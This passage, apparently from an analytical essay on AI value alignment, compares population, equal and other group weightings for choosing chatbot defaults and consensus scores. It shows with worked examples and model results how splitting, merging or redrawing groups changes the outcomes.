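| Phi-3.5 | 0.2749 | 0.2669 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2750 | 0.2681 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2835 | 0.2757 |

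Equal weights did better with all four models, by 0.5 to 3 per cent. On a smaller set of questions about health and the environment, they did better with three models and about the same with the fourth. These differences are small compared with the 8 to 26 per cent improvement over an earlier method, Modular Pluralism.

This result comes from errors in the estimates. Wu and colleagues found that the system tended to make larger errors for groups with more weight, especially in poorer countries, so population weights relied most on the worst estimates. If the estimates for every group were perfect, population weights would give exactly the right answer and equal weights usually would not, because a country's overall opinion is by definition the population-weighted average of its groups' opinions.

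Equal weights can give a more accurate estimate of national support than population weights when the system's error is greater for the larger group. Suppose 60 per cent of a group with four-fifths of the population supports a policy, along with 50 per cent of everyone else, so national support is 58 per cent. If the system estimates 75 per cent for the large group and 52 per cent for the small one, population weights give 70.4 per cent, more than 12 points too high. Equal weights give 63.5 per cent, less than six points too high. With perfect estimates, population weights would give 58 per cent and equal weights 55.

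The population weights were also approximate. The researchers had national figures for each trait but not for combinations of traits, so they multiplied the shares together. If half a country speaks one language and the same half follows one religion, 50 per cent of people have both traits, but multiplication gives 25 per cent. The researchers used a language model to remove implausible combinations, but this cannot fully correct the weights of those that remain.

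A third method, which the researchers called inverse weighting, did almost exactly as well as equal weighting. This result is less informative than it seems, because the two methods give nearly the same weights when there are many groups. Inverse weighting makes each group's weight proportional to one minus its share of the population. With 30 groups, a group with 10 per cent of the population gets a weight of 3.1 per cent, and a group with 1 per cent gets 3.4 per cent.

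None of this shows that equal weights are fairer. The experiment tested which weights came closest to the real distribution of opinion, and population weights could come closest if the system improved its estimates for large groups. A principle of fairness should not change because a language model gets better at guessing what large groups think. Wu and colleagues say that equal weighting is "not a universal fairness rule".

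### Describing opinion, choosing a default and offering several

Equal weights can be a useful correction when the aim is to describe what a population thinks. The question of what a population thinks has a correct answer, at least in principle, and the best weights are those that produce the closest estimate. With good data on each group, those are population weights. Using OpenAI's sample to describe world opinion would require reducing the weight of American answers to about an eighth. No group is entitled to more weight than its share of the population, because a description that exaggerates its support is wrong.

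Choosing one default for everyone is different from describing opinion, because some people will not get what they want. If 78 per cent of people support refusing religious jokes, including 90 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other, those figures do not determine whether the majority should prevail. That depends partly on what the minority stands to lose and whether its members can change the setting. OpenAI distinguishes hard rules, which users cannot override, from defaults, which they can. If users can change a default with one sentence, pooled weighting has the practical advantage that the fewest people need to change it. If nobody can change the rule, being outvoted harms the minority much more, and the case for giving it extra weight or a veto is stronger.

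In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues propose a veto rule under which a group's power to block a statement grows with its size. A coalition of 30 per cent of people can block a statement if all its members prefer the same 70 per cent of the alternatives to it. A coalition of 1 per cent can do so only if all its members prefer the same 99 per cent. Small groups can therefore block only statements they consider close to the worst possible.

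In the example, 14 of the 20 people in B do not support the refusal of religious jokes. As 14 per cent of the population, they could block it if they all preferred about 86 per cent of the alternatives to it. That seems unlikely for a rule about jokes but possible for a rule that insulted their religion. Chooi and colleagues point out that their rule protects any set of people who agree, whereas scores like those in Polis protect only groups that someone has identified beforehand. But their rule also weights groups in a way that is not obvious, because a coalition's power depends on which alternatives are listed. If an AI model writes the list, whoever chooses the model can make a minority's veto easier or harder to use.

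A developer can also avoid part of the conflict by giving each group its own default. If the chatbot refuses religious jokes for users in A and tells them for users in B, 86 of the 100 people get the behavior they prefer (72 in A and 14 in B), compared with 78 under a single default of refusal. This assumes that everyone who did not support refusal wants the jokes. With separate defaults, the developer needs neither parity nor proportional allocation between the groups. The other 14 people disagree with their own group's majority, so the developer still needs a rule for weighing views within each group. Letting each user choose would satisfy all 100 if those who disliked their default knew about the setting and changed it.

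OpenAI wrote in 2025 that future work could define several defaults for people with different values, and the Collective Intelligence Project hoped that communities would train models suited to their own cultures. Separate defaults or models may work well for humor, tone or the treatment of religious subjects, which mainly affect the person using the model, but they do not work for rules that protect other people. If two groups disagree about whether a chatbot should help find a stranger's home address, the stranger needs the same protection from users in both groups, which giving each group its preferred default would not provide.

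## What happens when groups are split, merged or redrawn?

Suppose two groups of 50 people have equal weight in a decision. If an official lists one of them as two groups of 25, parity gives each of the three groups a third of the weight. The 50 people in the divided group now have two-thirds of the weight instead of half, though no one's views have changed. Merging two groups under parity reduces their combined weight. Under proportional allocation, the two groups of 25 would get a quarter each, so their total would stay at half.

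Parity therefore depends on the partition, meaning how a population is divided into groups. This causes little trouble in Belgium, where a party cannot simply declare a third language group. It matters much more where officials, researchers or software decide what the groups are. For example, if the 40 seats on the UN's AI panel had been divided equally among the UN's five regional groups, Asia-Pacific would have had eight. If the UN had counted Asia-Pacific as two regions, the same countries would have had about 13.

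A defender of parity can reply that a new group sometimes deserves its own seats. If one people has become two, with separate institutions and loyalties, the founding-partners argument applies to both. But the defender must then explain what makes a group a people, and a list of age bands or survey clusters does not explain that.

Splitting a group can also change its total seats under proportional allocation, because of rounding. In the earlier 39-seat body, the middle group of 16 million people gets about eight seats. If it split into sixteen groups of 1 million, a method that rounds up would give them one seat each, for a total of 16, while the d'Hondt method, which rounds down, would give them none. These are extreme cases, because each new group is too small to earn a whole seat.

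### The same opinions, a different chatbot

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review 70 works, available by mid-October 2026, on representing varied human preferences in AI. Some of the systems they cover predict opinion by combining components that each represent a group or point of view. Wu and Bodhwani warn that if the components are weighted equally, splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence.

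The earlier example about religious jokes shows that this can change a model's behavior. In group A, 90 per cent wanted the chatbot to refuse such jokes and 70 per cent wanted it to give a warning first. In group B, which makes up a fifth of the population, 30 per cent wanted a refusal and 65 per cent wanted a warning. Suppose a researcher divides A into equal parts, perhaps by region, and opinion is the same in every part.

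| Parts of A | Equal-group average: refuse | Equal-group average: warn | Group-aware consensus: refuse | Group-aware consensus: warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 67.5% | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 70% | 68.3% | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 75% | 68.8% | 0.219 | 0.223 |
| 4 | 78% | 69% | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Splitting A in two switches the equal-group average from warning to refusal. Group-aware consensus does not switch until A is split into four. Every group then has 20 people, so equal-group and pooled weighting give the same average, and the majority regains the advantage of its size.

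### How the number of groups changes the score

Group-aware consensus has a further problem. Even when all groups think alike, the score usually falls as the number of groups rises.

| Number of groups | Score if 90% of every group agrees | Agreement needed in every group to reach 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 94% |

With a cut-off of 0.723, a statement that 90 per cent of every group supports passes with three groups and fails with four. A different number of groups would not necessarily have changed Anthropic's public constitution, because Huang and colleagues chose the number of ideas first and derived the cut-off from it. If every score had fallen evenly, the cut-off would have fallen too. The risk is greater for a developer who uses 0.723 as a fixed standard or compares scores from surveys with different numbers of groups.

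The usual correction for small samples adds to the effect. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, from the nonprofit behind Polis, suggests estimating each group's agreement as:

(agree votes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2)

This prevents a group with only one or two votes from getting an extreme score. But suppose 100 people vote on a statement and all agree. If they are divided into two groups of 50, each group's estimate is 51/52 and the score is 0.96. If they are divided into five groups of 20, each estimate is 21/22 and the score is 0.79.

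Taking the geometric mean removes most of the dependence on the number of groups:

geometric mean = (product of the groups' rates of agreement)^(1 ÷ number of groups)

If 90 per cent of every group agrees, the result is 0.9 regardless of the number of groups. A cut-off of 0.723 for two groups is equivalent to 0.85, which a developer could keep when the number of groups changes.

However, the geometric mean does not change the ranking of statements scored on the same groups. With A in four parts, refusal still beats the warning, by 0.72 to 0.69, because four of the five numbers in the product now come from A. If a developer gives each group an exponent equal to its share of the population, dividing A into identical parts has no effect, but refusal then wins by the same 0.72 to 0.69 even when A is undivided. B loses the equal weight that was the reason for using groups.

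Splitting a group along a line of disagreement changes the result even with these exponents. If 60 per cent of a group supports a statement, an equal split might produce one half with 90 per cent support and another with 30 per cent. The geometric mean of the two halves' support is 0.52, compared with 0.60 before the split.

### How many groups does Polis find?

The Computational Democracy Project warns that the score can vary significantly with the groups chosen, and says in *Opinion Groups* that there is no one "right way" to find them. Polis tries several numbers of groups and favors the number that puts participants closest to their own group and farthest from the others.

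*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. The Polis software must sort participants into two to five groups, so it looks for a division even when nearly everyone agrees. It also builds each new calculation on the previous one as votes arrive. When Gelauff recalculated the groups for 112 conversations from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of them, rising in 33 and falling in nine.

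Gelauff considers the new numbers different but not more correct. But if the number of groups rises from two to five, the score of a statement with 90 per cent support in every group drops from 0.81 to 0.59. Outsiders also have trouble checking the original groups, because the published data include the final votes but not the intermediate steps. Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from these data.

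### Equal persons or equal categories

The choice of partition also affects how researchers judge a model's fairness. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to invent characters with a given role and country. Each model created 30 chief executives in the United States, of whom 77 to 100 per cent were women, depending on the model. Whether that is too many depends on the comparison. Women are 33.0 per cent of actual American chief executives and 49.8 per cent of residents, and an equal split between the two categories would make them 50 per cent.

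Zheng and colleagues distinguish treating persons equally, where a category's target is its share of the population, from treating categories equally, where every category has the same target. Suppose a country is 80 per cent Christian and 20 per cent non-religious. Treating persons equally means that 80 per cent of the characters should be Christian, while treating categories equally means that 50 per cent should. If the list of categories then replaces "Christian" with "Catholic", "Protestant" and "Orthodox", the total Christian target rises to 75 per cent when categories are treated equally, but stays at 80 per cent when persons are.

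They measured how much this choice matters using 12 places, six roles, two output formats and two kinds of prompt, with 30 repetitions of each combination. This produced 8,640 outputs per model and 51,840 in total. The main results come from prompts that required each character's race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation to be stated but did not specify them. They compared the characters with each target on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap).

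| Model | Divergence from population shares | Divergence from equal categories | Average change in individual comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

Switching the target while keeping the same characters changed individual comparisons, such as the religions of one role in one country, by an average of 0.279 to 0.355, depending on the model. Overall scores moved by only 0.04 to 0.07 because some comparisons improved while others got worse. Gemini came closest to both targets, but last place switched between Claude and Qwen.

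Zheng and colleagues prefer equal persons because they see no defended reason to give members of a smaller category more weight. They add that equal persons is also a commitment, not a neutral fallback. It also requires deciding which persons count, since the proportion of women is very different among the country's residents and among its current chief executives. Proportional allocation avoids most of the splitting problem, but someone still has to decide who belongs to the population.

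### Settling the list in advance

Whoever draws the groups can greatly change the result of a rule that weights groups equally. Suppose 60 of 100 people support a proposal. If ten supporters form one group and everyone else forms another, the average of the two groups' support rates is 78 per cent. If ten opponents form the small group instead, the average is 33 per cent. Counting each person equally gives 60 per cent in both cases.

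One remedy is to fix the list of groups through a public procedure before anyone knows the results. A developer could consult on the groups, publish them and only then run its survey. It couldn't then try several partitions and keep the one it liked, though earlier surveys might still let it guess which would suit it. The list can also place groups within larger ones whose shares are fixed. In Lebanon, dividing a Muslim sect could change how the Muslim half of parliament is shared out, but not its total of 64 seats.

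Someone has to decide which groups the participants in the procedure come from. Groups already on the list have a reason to keep others off it. Under parity, recognizing a fifth group cuts each existing group's share from a quarter to a fifth. A fixed list can also become outdated, as a fixed ratio can.

Overlapping groups cause another difficulty. Suppose that, of 100 people, ten belong to a language minority and ten to a religious minority, including five who belong to both. The other 85 form the majority. If the three groups have equal weight and people count in every group they belong to, someone in both minorities has twice the weight of someone in only one, and 17 times that of someone in the majority. Forcing everyone to choose one group avoids the double counting but misdescribes the five people who belong to both. Population weights alone do not solve this because, as Wu and Bodhwani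 point out, the usual formula for combining groups works only if they do not overlap.

### Finding groups in people's votes

Grouping people by their votes, as Polis does, avoids the need for an official list of groups. A demographic group whose members disagree can be split across several opinion groups. People who announce a new identity do not form a new group unless they also vote differently from others.

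But organizers still influence the groups through the statements they choose. In Gelauff's sample, organizers typically wrote 23 statements before voting began, and about half used a setting that hid participants' statements until a moderator approved them. If most statements are about privacy, the software will mainly separate people by their views on privacy. A small language community whose members disagree about privacy may then be split among the larger groups, even if its members agree on a language question that few statements cover. Organizers could instead define the groups by answers to a few selected statements, an option mentioned in The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group*, but then their choice of statements would matter even more.

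Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, objects that Polis analyses only voting patterns, not what the statements mean. Rogier de la Rive Box, who led a civic association in a small Dutch city, told Connor that the association had tried Polis once and given it up. It saw no substantive connection between the statements Polis presented as a consensus. Connor found no other public complaint of this kind, so it may be unusual, but it points to a difference between an opinion cluster and a community. Members of a cluster may never have met, may have voted alike for different reasons, and have no one who can negotiate for them.

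### Letting similar groups share weight

Another approach keeps a list of groups but reduces the reward for splitting. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) proposes weights that near-duplicates share, for uses such as combining the questions in a tool that matches voters with parties. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) extends the method to any measure of distance, so that a campaign could not dominate a news feed by posting many versions of one message.

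The same method could weight groups of people. It starts with a small distance and links any groups that are closer together than that. Linked groups with exactly the same links count as one and divide its weight. The method repeats this for every distance up to a chosen limit and averages the results. If one of two equally weighted groups splits, and the other group is farther away than the limit, a simple version gives the two halves together:

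combined share = 1/2 + 1/6 × (distance between the halves ÷ limit)

If the two halves have identical views, together they keep half the weight. If their views differ by a tenth of the limit, their combined share is 51.7 per cent, and at the full limit it is two-thirds, as under ordinary parity.

Someone still has to choose the limit and the measure of distance. Berriaud and colleagues leave the measure open and say the choice should be transparent and agreed. If distance depends only on opinions, two peoples with separate histories get less weight whenever they agree. If it also includes language or religion, the dispute over which groups to recognize becomes one over how much each difference should count.

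### Publishing several results

A developer could also calculate results under several partitions and publish them all. Zheng and colleagues recommend reporting the spread when more than one target is defensible, and Gelauff advises organizers to run their own analysis after voting closes. If a statement does well whether the groups are regions, religions or opinion clusters, the choice of partition matters much less.

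This is informative but does not settle what to do when the results differ. If a statement had to pass under every partition, each partition would be another possible way to block it. The developer also chooses which partitions to publish, and there are too many to publish them all, since even ten small communities can be grouped in 115,975 ways.

Finer partitions leave fewer people in each group, as Wu and Bodhwani note. Four age bands, four regions and five religious categories produce 80 groups, averaging about 13 people each in a survey of 1,000. If 90 per cent of a group of 13 agrees, the standard error is about eight percentage points. Some of the differences between partitions will therefore be due to chance.

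### Counting persons, with a minimum for each group

A developer can instead count every person once and require a minimum level of support in each listed group. In the example about jokes, suppose the minimum is 50 per cent. Refusal has 78 per cent support overall but fails because only 30 per cent of B supports it. The warning passes, with 69 per cent overall and 65 per cent in B. Dividing A into two, three or four identical parts changes none of these figures.

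This rule also works better when memberships overlap. A person can belong to both a language minority and a religious minority without counting twice in the total, because the developer tests support in each group separately.

The partition still matters when it follows a disagreement. Thirteen of the 20 people in B support the warning. If the list splits B into one group of ten who all support it and another group of ten in which only three do, the warning fails. The chosen minimum also matters. If it were 70 per cent, neither option would pass even with B undivided, and the model would keep its existing behavior.

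Testing many small groups also produces failures by chance. Suppose 60 per cent of every group supports a statement, and the survey includes 25 people from each of 20 groups. There is about a 96 per cent chance that support will be below 50 per cent in at least one group's sample. A developer could allow for sampling error, but then a small group would need much stronger opposition to block anything.

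A minimum number of seats is easier to exploit than a minimum level of support. If every listed group gets at least one seat on a panel of 40, a group with 2.5 per cent of the population can go from one seat to two by splitting in two. Zheng and colleagues point out that any guaranteed minimum is incomplete until someone specifies which groups it covers, how high it is and how to divide what remains.
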